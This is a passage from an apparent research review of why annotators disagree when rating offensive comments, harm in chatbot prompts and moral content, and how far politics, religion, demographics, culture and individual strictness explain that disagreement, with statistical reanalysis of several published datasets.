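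This gap affects how to read the large differences between individuals. If religious annotators were stricter than secular ones of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the difference would appear in Homan and colleagues' models as individual strictness. If the two groups disagreed only about sexual content, much of the difference would end up in the residual, along with careless answers.

Datasets that record annotators' religious and political leanings usually have fewer labels per item. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyses the image ratings alongside one such dataset, a toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues (2021) with more than 17,000 annotators but only five labels per comment.

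## Annotators' politics, religion and moral values

When a dataset has only a few items, researchers can collect hundreds of labels for each and give annotators a long questionnaire about their beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 US annotators on Mechanical Turk, of whom 29% were conservative and 59% liberal. Every annotator rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 social media posts, then answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

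### Conservatives change sides

Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as "Where is white history month?" Another five used African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, without swearing or prejudice. The last five contained swearwords that did not refer to any social group, as in a complaint about mosquito bites. Sap and colleagues averaged each annotator's ratings within each category and correlated the averages with annotators' traits.

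| Annotator trait | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conservative | −0.374 | −0.441 | 0.076 (borderline) | 0.171 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.513 | −0.574 | 0.089 | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.451 | 0.528 | not significant | not significant |
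| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.394 | −0.467 | not significant | not significant |
| Traditionalism | −0.206 | −0.237 | not significant | 0.252 |

Conservative annotators found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but the vulgar posts more offensive. Both correlations are significant (p < 0.001) and come from the same people using the same scale. If conservatives were more lenient in general, or avoided the top of the scale, both correlations would be negative. The political difference is therefore an item-annotator interaction that many members of a group share. Pooling the posts would hide most of it. If ratings were equally spread in each category and politics made no difference to ratings of the posts in African American English, the correlation between politics and an annotator's average over all 15 posts would be about −0.1.

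This study has weaker evidence for the better-known reversal, in which conservatives rate anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals do, but posts in African American English as more racist. Conservatives did rate the African American English posts slightly more racist, but the correlation just missed significance at the 5% level, and no trait significantly predicted how offensive annotators found these posts. Even if the true correlation were zero, politics would still interact with the type of post, because the strong political difference on anti-Black posts would be absent for posts in African American English.

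### How much politics explains

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance that each trait explains. Politics explains 14% of the variance in annotators' average offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts, and racist beliefs explain 26%. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and White annotators 3.59, so race would explain only about 2% of the variance even if the two groups were the same size.

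Averaging over five posts smooths out errors and reactions to particular posts, so these traits explain less of the disagreement on a single post. If annotators' ratings of any two anti-Black posts correlated at 0.4, politics would explain about 7% of the disagreement on one post and racist beliefs about 14%. Even 7% is several times the share that race explains in Rastogi and colleagues' image ratings, judging by the gap between Black and White annotators.

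The correlation between racist beliefs and ratings partly reflects the same opinion measured twice. The questionnaire measured whether annotators denied racial inequality or resented minorities, and someone who denies that Black Americans face discrimination has almost answered the question of whether it is racist to ask for a white history month. Annotators also answered the questionnaire after rating the posts and may have kept their answers consistent with their ratings. This is less likely to have affected political identity, since few people would change it after reading 15 posts. But Sap and colleagues correlated each trait with the ratings separately, so it is unclear whether politics makes a difference among people who hold the same beliefs about race.

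Sap and colleagues also chose the posts by hand, and several of the anti-Black ones resemble arguments from American politics, such as one about white people and government benefits. A large political gap on such posts is unsurprising. Having 641 annotators makes the estimates for these 15 posts precise, but it does not show how people would rate other posts.

For a second study, Sap and colleagues drew 571 posts from existing datasets and recruited 173 annotators. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Using the same mix for every post made it hard to mistake differences in severity between posts for differences between groups. The analysis also gave each annotator a separate baseline.

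In this study, conservatives rated posts in African American English, some of which contained swearing, as more offensive (coefficient 0.143) and more racist (0.206). The racism coefficient rose to 0.465 for posts containing a form of the n-word that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Annotators' politics did not significantly predict their ratings of the 113 anti-Black posts, but annotators with more racist beliefs gave those posts lower ratings. The anti-Black posts received about 680 labels, or four per annotator, so the study may have been too small to detect a moderate political difference.

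The well-known finding that annotators' politics affects their ratings of anti-Black posts and African American English in opposite directions combines one result from each of the two studies. Neither study by itself found significant effects in opposite directions. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly on African American English in either study, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to.

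### Politics and religion among 17,280 annotators

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings from 17,280 US annotators on 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Annotators received random batches of 20 comments, and five people rated each comment. Kumar and colleagues counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic and estimated how each annotator trait changed the odds of that label, holding the other traits constant.

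| Annotator trait | Compared with | Odds ratio for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Independent | Liberal | 0.90 |
| Religion "not too important" | Religion not important | 1.22 |
| Religion "somewhat important" | Religion not important | 1.57 |
| Religion "very important" | Religion not important | 1.84 |

Conservatives and liberals were about equally strict on average, but they may have disagreed about which comments were toxic. The collection includes insults aimed at liberals and at Republicans, and if each side objected more to attacks on itself, the differences would cancel out in the average. The estimate also controls for how important religion is to each person, so if conservatives are more often religious, any extra strictness linked to religion would not show up as a political difference.

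The odds that an annotator labels a comment "toxic" rise with each step in how important religion is to them, a pattern that chance would be unlikely to produce. But the effect explains little of the disagreement on a typical comment. If annotators who consider religion unimportant call 25% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 1.84 implies a rate of about 38% among those who consider it very important. If the two groups are the same size, this 13-point gap accounts for about 2% of the disagreement.

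The model only partly accounts for repeated labels from the same person. Its quasi-binomial distribution widens the margins of error when the number of "toxic" labels varies between annotators by more than chance would predict, but Maurer and colleagues point out that the model has no separate baseline for each annotator or item. Some people also seem to have completed more than one batch, since 17,280 batches of 20 would produce only 345,600 ratings, and five ratings for every comment require 538,100.

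These problems probably do not threaten the result for religion. The published standard errors are roughly twice as large as they would be if the labels were independent, so the correction appears to have had an effect. The coefficient for "very important" is about 30 times its standard error and would still be significant after a much larger correction. Comments also went to annotators at random, which should keep differences in severity from biasing the average effect. The model cannot show whether the effect of politics or religion changes from one comment to another.

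Relying on self-reports is a more serious problem. Annotators for whom religion was very important also gave more reasons for calling a comment toxic. Compared with annotators who considered religion unimportant, they had 1.88 times the odds of calling a toxic comment a threat, 1.45 times for an insult and 1.31 times for an attack on someone's identity. They may object to more kinds of speech, or they may tend to give emphatic answers to any question, which would lead them to report both that religion is very important and that many comments are toxic. An attention check that asked annotators to recall the term "toxic" would not remove people who answer this way.

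### Who was recruited, and for which comments

Studies of crowdworkers often include few devout or conservative people, but in Kumar and colleagues' study, 31% of annotators considered religion very important and 27% were conservative. These people may not resemble other religious or conservative Americans. All of them worked on Mechanical Turk, 77% were under 45, and the survey did not ask which religion they followed. Several older hate-speech datasets have a worse problem because, as Sap and colleagues note, their creators selected crowdworkers for their liberal views, which would leave little political disagreement to find.

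Kumar and colleagues also favoured divisive comments. In a pilot, annotators agreed least about comments with middling to fairly high scores from Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity classifier, so the researchers drew half the final collection from comments scoring between 0.5 and 0.8. Annotators gave differing ratings on 85% of comments, though the figure would probably be lower in a random sample of online comments. The selection probably also widened the percentage-point gaps between groups, because a difference in strictness has more effect on borderline comments. It is less likely to explain why religious annotators were stricter at all.

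Kumar and colleagues also tested whether Perspective's scores could predict which comments annotators did not want to see. A single cut-off for everyone was 37% accurate. Cut-offs that varied with how important religion was to the annotator raised accuracy to at most 41%, and cut-offs that varied with politics did not raise it. Giving each annotator a personal cut-off raised average accuracy to 68%. Much of the difference between people therefore seems to lie within religious and political groups. However, the comparison favours personal cut-offs, because Kumar and colleagues fitted each one to very few decisions and do not describe testing it on separate comments.

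### Moral values across countries

Two people may both call themselves conservative even though one values respect for authority and the other mainly wants lower taxes. *D3CODE* (2024), which introduced the 21-country dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed as D3, measured values more directly. The annotators completed a questionnaire about six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They also rated the offensiveness of online comments that the researchers had chosen as likely to divide people. The version of the dataset that Maurer and colleagues prepared for analysis has 4,402 comments, with an average of 32 annotators each.

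The argument for measuring values is that people in the same demographic group can hold different ones. Agreement within regions is low, and values might explain some of the disagreement. Values also seem to account for some of the differences between cultures. In a mediation analysis, moral concerns about care and purity partly mediated cultural differences in what people found offensive, meaning that the differences shrank once researchers took those concerns into account.

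This is evidence that country is partly a proxy for values, but not that those values cause the ratings. People from a culture where respondents readily use the top of a scale would score higher on care and give higher offensiveness ratings even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

The original analysis of D3CODE cannot show whether moral foundations predict ratings better than country, age or gender, because it compared groups of annotators without fitting a regression that estimates the effects of all these traits together. Maurer and colleagues, who classify that analysis as descriptive, later fitted multilevel models to both D3CODE and the dataset by Kumar and colleagues.

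### Moral profiles and demographic traits

In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators' moral values simply follow from age or gender, in which case a questionnaire about those values would add little. They studied "canceling", the public shunning of celebrities for perceived wrongdoing, and recruited 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers instead of crowdworkers. These 57 annotators completed a moral foundations questionnaire and judged YouTube comments about six celebrities. There was no significant correlation between their moral foundations and their gender, age or type of involvement.

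With 57 people, the test could have detected only fairly strong links, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Age also varied little, as all but three annotators belonged to the two youngest generations. Lo and colleagues did not test politics or religion, which are more likely to be related to moral foundations. For example, Sap and colleagues link traditionalism with conservative ideology in the United States. Their traditionalism scale covers obedience and respect for elders, which resemble the authority foundation.

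Lo and colleagues then divided the annotators into two clusters by moral profile. The smaller cluster placed more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The annotators had rated each comment from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable).

| Celebrity in the comments | Higher loyalty, authority and purity (16 people) | Other annotators (41 people) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.06 | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.05 |
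| Kanye West | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.67 |
| Lizzo | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.64 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.90 | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.27 | 2.05 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| All six | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.07 | 1.96 |

The two moral clusters had the same overall average, but the smaller cluster was stricter about comments on Bailey and DeGeneres and more lenient about the rest. Lo and colleagues conclude that morality's influence depends on the event, and that morality explains disagreement independently of demographic traits.

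The averages only weakly support this conclusion. The gap between the moral clusters averages 0.12 points across the six celebrities, the same as the gap between women and men. Chance could also produce gaps of this size. If annotators' personal averages for one celebrity had a standard deviation of half a point, the gap between clusters of 16 and 41 people would have a standard error of about 0.15.

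The annotators agreed more about whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity, or was neutral (alpha 0.50), than about whether it was acceptable (alpha 0.22). Misunderstanding the writer's intention is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed about acceptability.

### Psychiatrists with different clinical approaches

People with the same professional training can also apply different values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 language model replies to invented mental-health prompts, using a shared rubric with eight measures of safety and quality. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on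 ADHD.

Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks rather than measurement error.

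With only three psychiatrists, we can't separate the effect of a framework from each psychiatrist's own habits. One measure had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement. A fixed difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha, as it did for the four annotators in table A. The interviews make the framework explanation more plausible, but people can also come up with a principled reason for a rating after giving it. A stronger test would be to recruit many psychiatrists, classify their approaches before they rate anything, and check whether those with the same approach agree more with one another.

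The psychiatrists' ratings show that shared training and a common rubric are not enough to produce agreement. The ratings don't rule out an effect of demographic traits, and Jafari and colleagues themselves describe clinical frameworks as partly a product of personal and cultural experience.

### From toxicity to moral judgment

Sap and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues asked people to react to speech, often about groups that the annotators belonged to or disliked. Personal exposure mattered in these tasks. In Kumar and colleagues' data, LGBTQ+ annotators had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, and people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds. A white lie about a birthday dinner does not target a social group, and an annotator's views on racism or free speech have little bearing on how they judge it. The size of the political gap on anti-Black posts is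 therefore a poor guide to its size on everyday dilemmas. Lourie and colleagues found little sign that annotators fell into hidden groups when judging such dilemmas.

Offensiveness and wrongness are also different judgments. Someone can find swearing unpleasant without thinking it immoral, or condemn a polite lie that nobody would call toxic. Religious annotators' strictness about online comments may not extend to lying, tipping or keeping a friend's secret. Lo and colleagues asked whether comments were acceptable, which is closer to a moral question, and found only small differences between annotators with different moral profiles.

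The pattern in the toxicity studies is more likely to apply to moral judgments than the exact numbers are. Conservatives and liberals differed most on posts about race, where their political beliefs were directly relevant. They would probably differ in a similar way on rules about abortion or guns, but not on a dispute over parsley on a roommate's eggs.

Testing this requires moral or safety items on many subjects and annotators who have reported their beliefs. PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, records annotators' politics and religion, but DICES does not. This information is most useful when the same annotators also judge items to which their politics or religion should be irrelevant. Without those items, researchers can't tell whether annotators disagree about the subject or differ in how strict they are generally.

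## Regressions that model items and annotators together

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has most of what such a test requires. In it, 100 US annotators rated the same 150 chatbot prompts, on subjects from gun sales to self-harm, for how harmful a helpful answer would be. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather, to 100, for a question about trafficking children. Annotators also reported their politics, how important religion was to them and eight other demographic traits. They then completed questionnaires on moral foundations, values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, and Li and colleagues condensed the answers into three factors.

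The first three regressions predict ratings from features of the prompts or traits of the annotators. R² is the share of the variance in ratings that the predictors explain.

| Predictors | Separate baselines for | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 42 features of the prompt, such as harm to children | Annotators | 0.273 |
| 10 annotator traits | Prompts | 0.023 |
| 24 annotator traits and pairs of traits | Prompts | 0.069 |

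Li and colleagues used lasso regression, which drops predictors that add little to the others. Annotators gave higher ratings if they used social media more or had encountered more toxicity online, and lower ratings if they were male, liberal or more educated. The lasso dropped race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion. Importance of religion correlated with liberal politics at −0.45, so it may have been dropped because politics already accounted for its effect.

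### Why prompts explain more than people

Prompt features explained about 12 times as much variance as annotator traits. Li and colleagues built the prompts to differ in severity, so this does not show that disagreement comes mainly from the prompts. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, from harmless to plainly harmful. In one series, the mildest version asks how to buy a gun legally, a middle one asks about private sales with no questions asked, and the worst asks for a guide to smuggling guns. An algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range but with some at every level.

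Nearly everyone rates the smuggling guide above the legal purchase. This shared difference raises the R² for prompt features but adds nothing to within-item variance. If Li and colleagues had used only prompts from the middle level, prompt features would probably have explained less of the total variance and traits more, even if every annotator had given those prompts the same ratings. Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the design limits how much traits can explain.

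A fairer measure is the share of within-item variance that traits explain. Li and colleagues do not report the within-item variance, but one of their checks gives an upper limit. They replaced the prompt features with 70 predictors computed from a language model's internal activations, and R² rose to 0.391. These predictors have the same value for every annotator who rates a prompt, so they can explain only differences between prompts. At least 39% of the variance therefore lies between prompts, and at most 61% within them. Dividing the variance that traits explain by 0.61 gives about 4% of the disagreement for the ten traits and about 11% for the model with pairs of traits. If half of the variance lay between prompts, the shares would be about 5% and 14%.

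Li and colleagues also let the effects of traits vary with the content of the prompt. White, straight and liberal annotators raised their ratings more than others did when a prompt involved harm to children. Annotators who considered religion important did the same for sexual content, although religion had not predicted ratings overall. These item-annotator interactions are small, and the largest coefficient is 0.036 standard deviations. If the 21 significant interactions were uncorrelated, they would together explain about 2% of the disagreement.

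### How strict individuals can look like a strict group

The regressions on annotator traits included a baseline for each prompt but not for each annotator. Forbes and colleagues' analysis of Social Chemistry has the same weakness. Suppose five women and five men each rate 150 prompts, and one of the women is extremely strict. Without annotator baselines, the regression treats her ratings as if they came from 150 different women. With them, it compares five women with five men, so one unusually strict woman is only weak evidence that women are stricter in general.

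Maurer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 annotators rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens (2023), who created the dataset, had reported differences by race and age using a model with baselines for items only. Maurer and colleagues refitted that model, then added baselines for annotators. Some of the coefficients are below, each measured against a reference group.

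| Annotator group | Difference in rating | Standard error, items only | p-value, items only | Standard error, items and annotators | p-value, items and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–29 | −0.30 | 0.045 | < 0.001 | 0.159 | 0.064 |
| Black | 0.18 | 0.045 | < 0.001 | 0.160 | 0.242 |
| Hispanic | −0.41 | 0.078 | < 0.001 | 0.279 | 0.156 |
| Graduate degree | 0.07 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.481 |
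| Woman | −0.02 | 0.020 | 0.296 | 0.072 | 0.839 |

In the first model, 14 of the 16 coefficients were significant. In the second, none were. The estimated differences hardly changed, but their standard errors grew about 3.6-fold. The expected growth follows from a standard formula:

growth in standard error = √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the share of within-item variance that comes from annotators' strictness. POPQUORN has about 50 labels per annotator, so 3.6-fold growth implies that ρ is about 0.24, which means strictness accounts for roughly a quarter of the disagreement.

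The groups may differ even though the differences are no longer significant. The best estimate is still that annotators aged 25 to 29 rate comments 0.3 points lower than the reference group, but with 262 people, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Most of the gaps would have to exceed about 0.3 points to be significant.

The problem is worse in PluriHarms, which has 150 ratings per annotator and only 100 annotators. If strictness accounted for the same share of within-item variance as in POPQUORN, the correct standard errors of the trait coefficients should be about six times those from a model without annotator baselines. If the ten traits were uncorrelated and equally important, each would have a coefficient of about 0.05 standard deviations, with a correct standard error of about 0.04. Few would then be significant, so the finding about politics is tentative.

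The estimates of 4% and 11% are also probably too high. In a sample of 100 people, ten irrelevant traits will explain about a tenth of the differences in strictness by chance, and 24 such traits will explain nearly a quarter. If strictness makes up 24% of the disagreement, irrelevant traits would explain 2.4% and 5.8% of the disagreement. Li and colleagues also selected their predictors for fit. They chose the larger model's predictors from 13 traits and factors and their 78 pairs, which gave them 91 candidates, nearly as many as there were annotators.

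### What remains with baselines for every annotator

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues gave baselines to both items and annotators in four harmful-language datasets. Their predictors were annotator traits, linguistic features of the text such as the number of hateful words, and interactions. Each model had between 455 and 1,652 effects, and testing so many separately would produce dozens of false positives. So they used a Bayesian model with a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most effects are close to zero. It shrinks small or uncertain estimates towards zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged. An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

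| Dataset | Annotators after filtering | Models fitted | Surviving annotator traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | One | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | One | None |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | One for each random half of the annotators | Only "care" in both halves |
| Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings | 10,958 | Three, on subsets covering about 16% of the data | Only "fine to see" and "should be removed" in all three |

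In POPQUORN, 5 of the 7 surviving features were linguistic, as were 11 of the 15 in Measuring Hate Speech. Like the prompt features in PluriHarms, these linguistic features mainly describe severity, so they are relevant to disagreement only where they interact with annotator traits.

Such interactions survived in POPQUORN, Measuring Hate Speech and D3CODE, but none survived in more than one subset of the toxicity ratings. In at least one half of D3CODE, slurs related to prostitution affected women's ratings differently from men's. In Measuring Hate Speech, the effect of words expressing surprise depended on the annotator's ideology. Two annotator traits could also affect ratings jointly when neither did alone. Older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A test for age or ideology alone would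 average over these opposite differences.

In one interaction in Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to texts with many misspellings, slang words and non-Latin characters. When Maurer and colleagues inspected the data, they found that more Hindu annotators than usual had happened to receive these texts, and had tended to rate them as not hateful. Each item in this dataset has only about four annotators, so uneven assignment can look like a cultural difference. A crossed design such as PluriHarms avoids this problem because every annotator rates every item.

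Individual differences between annotators can also distort the interaction estimates, even when the model includes annotator baselines. A baseline accounts for Ana being stricter than Ben on every comment, but not for Ana being unusually sensitive to slurs. If a few older annotators happen to be very sensitive to slurs, their reactions can look like an effect of age. Preventing this would require estimating a separate sensitivity for each annotator, known as a random slope. Maurer and colleagues left out random slopes because their models already took days to run. Li and colleagues' trait-by-prompt model had none either.

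### Care, and two questions that restate the label

"Care" in the D3CODE result is the moral foundation that measures how much weight someone gives to protecting vulnerable people from harm. It predicted strictness in two separate samples of about 2,150 people, in models that also included their country, age, gender and social status. This is the best evidence in the four datasets that a general annotator trait predicts strictness. It also answers whether moral values still matter once a single model accounts for demographic traits, which the original analysis of D3CODE left open.

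About half of the surviving effects in D3CODE recurred in the other half of the annotators. Maurer and colleagues take the effects that did not recur, such as a different response to abusive words among annotators in Egypt, as a sign of variation within groups. Some of the mismatch may come from the cut-off, since an interval that barely excludes zero in one sample will often include it in the next. Both halves also rated the same comments, so the effects that recurred might still not extend to other comments.

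In the toxicity ratings, the only two traits to remain in all three subsets were answers about the comment being rated: whether the annotator was personally fine with seeing it and whether it should be removed. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually call it toxic, so these answers nearly restate the label and don't explain why one annotator objects and another does not.

Including these questions can also hide real causes. Kumar and colleagues found that religious annotators were more likely to call comments toxic. If religious people object more to a comment, they will both rate it as more toxic and want it removed. Religion will then explain little of the remaining variation in ratings once a model controls for wanting the comment removed. Religion's absence from the surviving predictors therefore does not contradict Kumar and colleagues' result.

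Maurer and colleagues call their approach quite conservative. The horseshoe prior is designed to discard weak effects, and splitting the two largest datasets makes the remaining estimates less certain. A trait that really explained 1% of the disagreement could still be discarded, especially in POPQUORN. The results are therefore stronger evidence against large, general effects of the recorded traits than against small ones.

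Maurer and colleagues conclude that much of the variation may come from differences in how individual annotators react to particular items, more than from annotator traits or items alone. This is plausible, but their models do not measure it, because reactions that no recorded trait predicts are left in the residual along with careless answers.

### What a 5% reduction means

Saakyan and colleagues also gave each item and each annotator a baseline, but asked a narrower question, whether annotators' traits explain why some are stricter than others. They first fitted a model with only the baselines to measure how much annotators differ in strictness. They then added either demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) or the annotator's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values, such as Catholic Europe. If a trait explains some of the difference in strictness, the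 unexplained variance between annotators shrinks.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
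| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
| D3CODE | Online comments | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Online posts | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Adding cultural zones to a model that already included demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, so differences between zones are not simply differences in age, gender or ethnicity. But the average reduction in annotator variance depends heavily on CulturalFrames, in which annotators from each culture rated a different set of images, so differences between zones could come from the images. Without that dataset, cultural zones reduce annotator variance by about 3% on average.

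These percentages are shares of the variance in strictness, which is only part of the disagreement. In CREHate, where annotators from five countries judged the same posts, the annotator variance is 0.53 on the model's hidden scale, and the residual variance in this kind of model is fixed at about 3.29. Strictness therefore accounts for about 14% of the disagreement on a post, and the 5.6% reduction from demographics is 0.8% of that disagreement. Even in DICES, where strictness accounts for about 42% of the disagreement within a conversation according to Homan and colleagues' figures, a 5% reduction would be only about 2% of the disagreement.

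The models also include culture only as a shift in a person's ratings that is the same for every item, so the 5% leaves out any cultural difference that changes from item to item.

### How the culturally sensitive items were found

Saakyan and colleagues looked for differences on single items with a separate score. For each of their four cultural quadrants, they started from the assumption that any true rate of "unsafe" answers between 0% and 100% was equally likely. They updated it with the quadrant's votes to get H, the probability that a majority of the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The score for a quadrant is high when its own H is high and the others are low:

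sensitivity = H for this quadrant × (1 − H) for each other quadrant with enough votes

An item counts as culturally sensitive if the score exceeds 0.5 for exactly one quadrant. For the comment disparaging the Catholic Church, five "unsafe" votes out of five give an H of 0.98 and none out of eight gives 0.002, so the score is about 0.98. Another comment, with two "unsafe" votes out of three against none out of eight, scores only 0.69. It still passes the threshold, but would fall below it if one of those two votes changed.

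Roughly 10% of items pass at a threshold of 0.5, but only 0.4% pass at 0.9, which requires evidence nearly as strong as that for the comment about the Church. Unlike the permutation tests for the Group Association Index, the score does not compare quadrants with random groups of the same size, so it is unclear how many of the 10% would pass by chance.

The score also reflects general strictness. In DICES-990, annotators in India and the United States judged the same 990 conversations, usually with enough votes from each country for a fairly reliable majority. Of the 130 sensitive conversations, 107 had an "unsafe" majority only in the quadrant that contains India, and 23 only in the one with the United States. The Indian majority was also stricter overall, calling 223 conversations unsafe, compared with 127 for the American majority. A uniform difference in strictness could produce most of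 the 107, because it matters most for conversations near the dividing line, but not the 23, which must come from chance or from item-annotator interactions.

The distinction matters for explaining disagreement, but it may not matter to a company deciding what to block, since a US-only pool would miss the 107 conversations either way. The score also doesn't count disagreement on items that two quadrants rate unsafe and two rate safe.

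### Where the three analyses agree and differ

All three analyses found that general differences between recorded groups explain little of the disagreement. These differences explain about 4% in PluriHarms, which is probably an overestimate, and demographics explain about 1% in CREHate. In Maurer and colleagues' models, "care" was the only general trait retained in every sample of a dataset. All three analyses also found that some group differences depend on the item, but none measured how much of the disagreement these interactions explain in total.

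Saakyan and colleagues and Maurer and colleagues both analysed D3CODE. Saakyan and colleagues found an effect of cultural zone (p < 0.001). Maurer and colleagues split the annotators into two halves and found no country whose general effect held in both. Both results can be right, because a cultural difference that explains 5% of the variance in strictness is easy to detect with 4,309 annotators, but harder to detect when they are divided into two samples and 21 countries and a prior removes weak effects. Maurer and colleagues also included moral foundations in their model. If people in some countries are stricter because they care more about harm, including "care" reduces the estimated effect of country.

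The two groups do agree that the effects of demographics in D3CODE depend on where annotators are from. Saakyan and colleagues found clear variation between cultural zones there but in none of their other datasets, and Maurer and colleagues found that age and social status had different effects among Egyptian annotators. D3CODE recruited people of different ages and genders within each region, so it is better suited than the other datasets to detecting these differences.

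The choice of items affects the results for PluriHarms most. Its wide range of severity explains the high R² for prompts, so we can infer little from that R² about disagreement in any dataset. Selection also affects the 10% of culturally sensitive items. D3CODE and DIVE favoured items likely to divide people, and a random sample of chatbot conversations or online comments would probably contain fewer of them.

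The effects of politics and religion are hard to compare across studies because the studies recorded different traits. Saakyan and colleagues included neither in their models. In PluriHarms, politics predicted ratings and importance of religion did not, while Kumar and colleagues found the reverse among 17,280 people. The larger study is better evidence about average differences, since the 100 annotators in PluriHarms are too few to estimate the effects of two correlated traits. But Kumar and colleagues collected reactions to online comments, while PluriHarms collected ratings of the harm a chatbot could do by answering a prompt. Someone who finds swearing offensive for religious reasons may have no particular view on questions about untraceable guns.

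## Predicting individual labels from group membership or from past labels

Regressions divide up the variation in existing labels, but researchers can also compare groups and individuals by predicting new labels. Knowing Ana's religion or politics should help a model predict how she will label a new item if social groups drive disagreement, but her own past labels should help more if individual differences drive it. Kumar and colleagues ran a rough version of this test when they set cut-offs for toxic comments. Personal cut-offs improved accuracy far more than cut-offs based on religion.

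| What the model receives | What an improvement over the text alone suggests |
|---|---|
| Text only | This is the baseline |
| Text and the annotator's demographics | Members of a group share labelling habits |
| Text and an annotator identifier | The annotator has stable habits, whatever their cause |
| Text and some of the annotator's past labels | The same, and the method also works for people who were not in the training data |

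An annotator's identifier helps only if the training data include that annotator's labels. Xu and Jurgens describe two common ways to use one. The model can have a separate final layer for each annotator, or it can represent each annotator by a list of numbers called an embedding, so that annotators with similar labeling habits have similar numbers. Embeddings work better when thousands of annotators each label only a few items.

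Whether group membership improves prediction also depends on the score. Suppose 38% of religious annotators and 25% of secular ones call a comment toxic. The best guess for anyone in either group is "not toxic", so knowing the group cannot improve accuracy, though scores based on predicted probabilities can still detect the difference. Accuracy can improve when the groups' majorities disagree, as they did for White and Black annotators in the lynching conversation from DICES. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 of them would be right 52% of the time, and guessing each group's majority label would be right 67% of the time.

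### Why groups need a test on new annotators

Once a model has labels from Ana, they already contain most of what her group could reveal about her. Suppose strictness accounts for 24% of the disagreement, as in POPQUORN, and demographics explain 5% of the differences in strictness, which is about the average that Saakyan and colleagues found. For a new annotator, demographics would then explain 1.2% of the disagreement. Past labels reveal strictness much faster:

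share of strictness differences explained by n past labels = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of disagreement due to strictness, and the analyst compares each past label with the item's average. When ρ is 0.24, one past label explains 24% of the differences in strictness between annotators, and 17 labels explain 84%. Adding demographics to those 17 labels would explain only about another 0.03% of the disagreement. A study of annotators whose past labels are known could therefore find no benefit from demographics even if groups differed.

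Demographics can also seem more useful than they are when a model is tested on annotators it has already seen, because a detailed profile may identify one person. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, the 262 annotators who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN have 177 different combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education, so at least 92 of them have a profile nobody else shares. A model can memorize how these people label without learning anything about their groups.

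The strict test of whether group membership helps predict individual labels is to leave some annotators out of training, then compare predictions of their labels from text and demographics with predictions from text alone.

### Demographics added to individual habits

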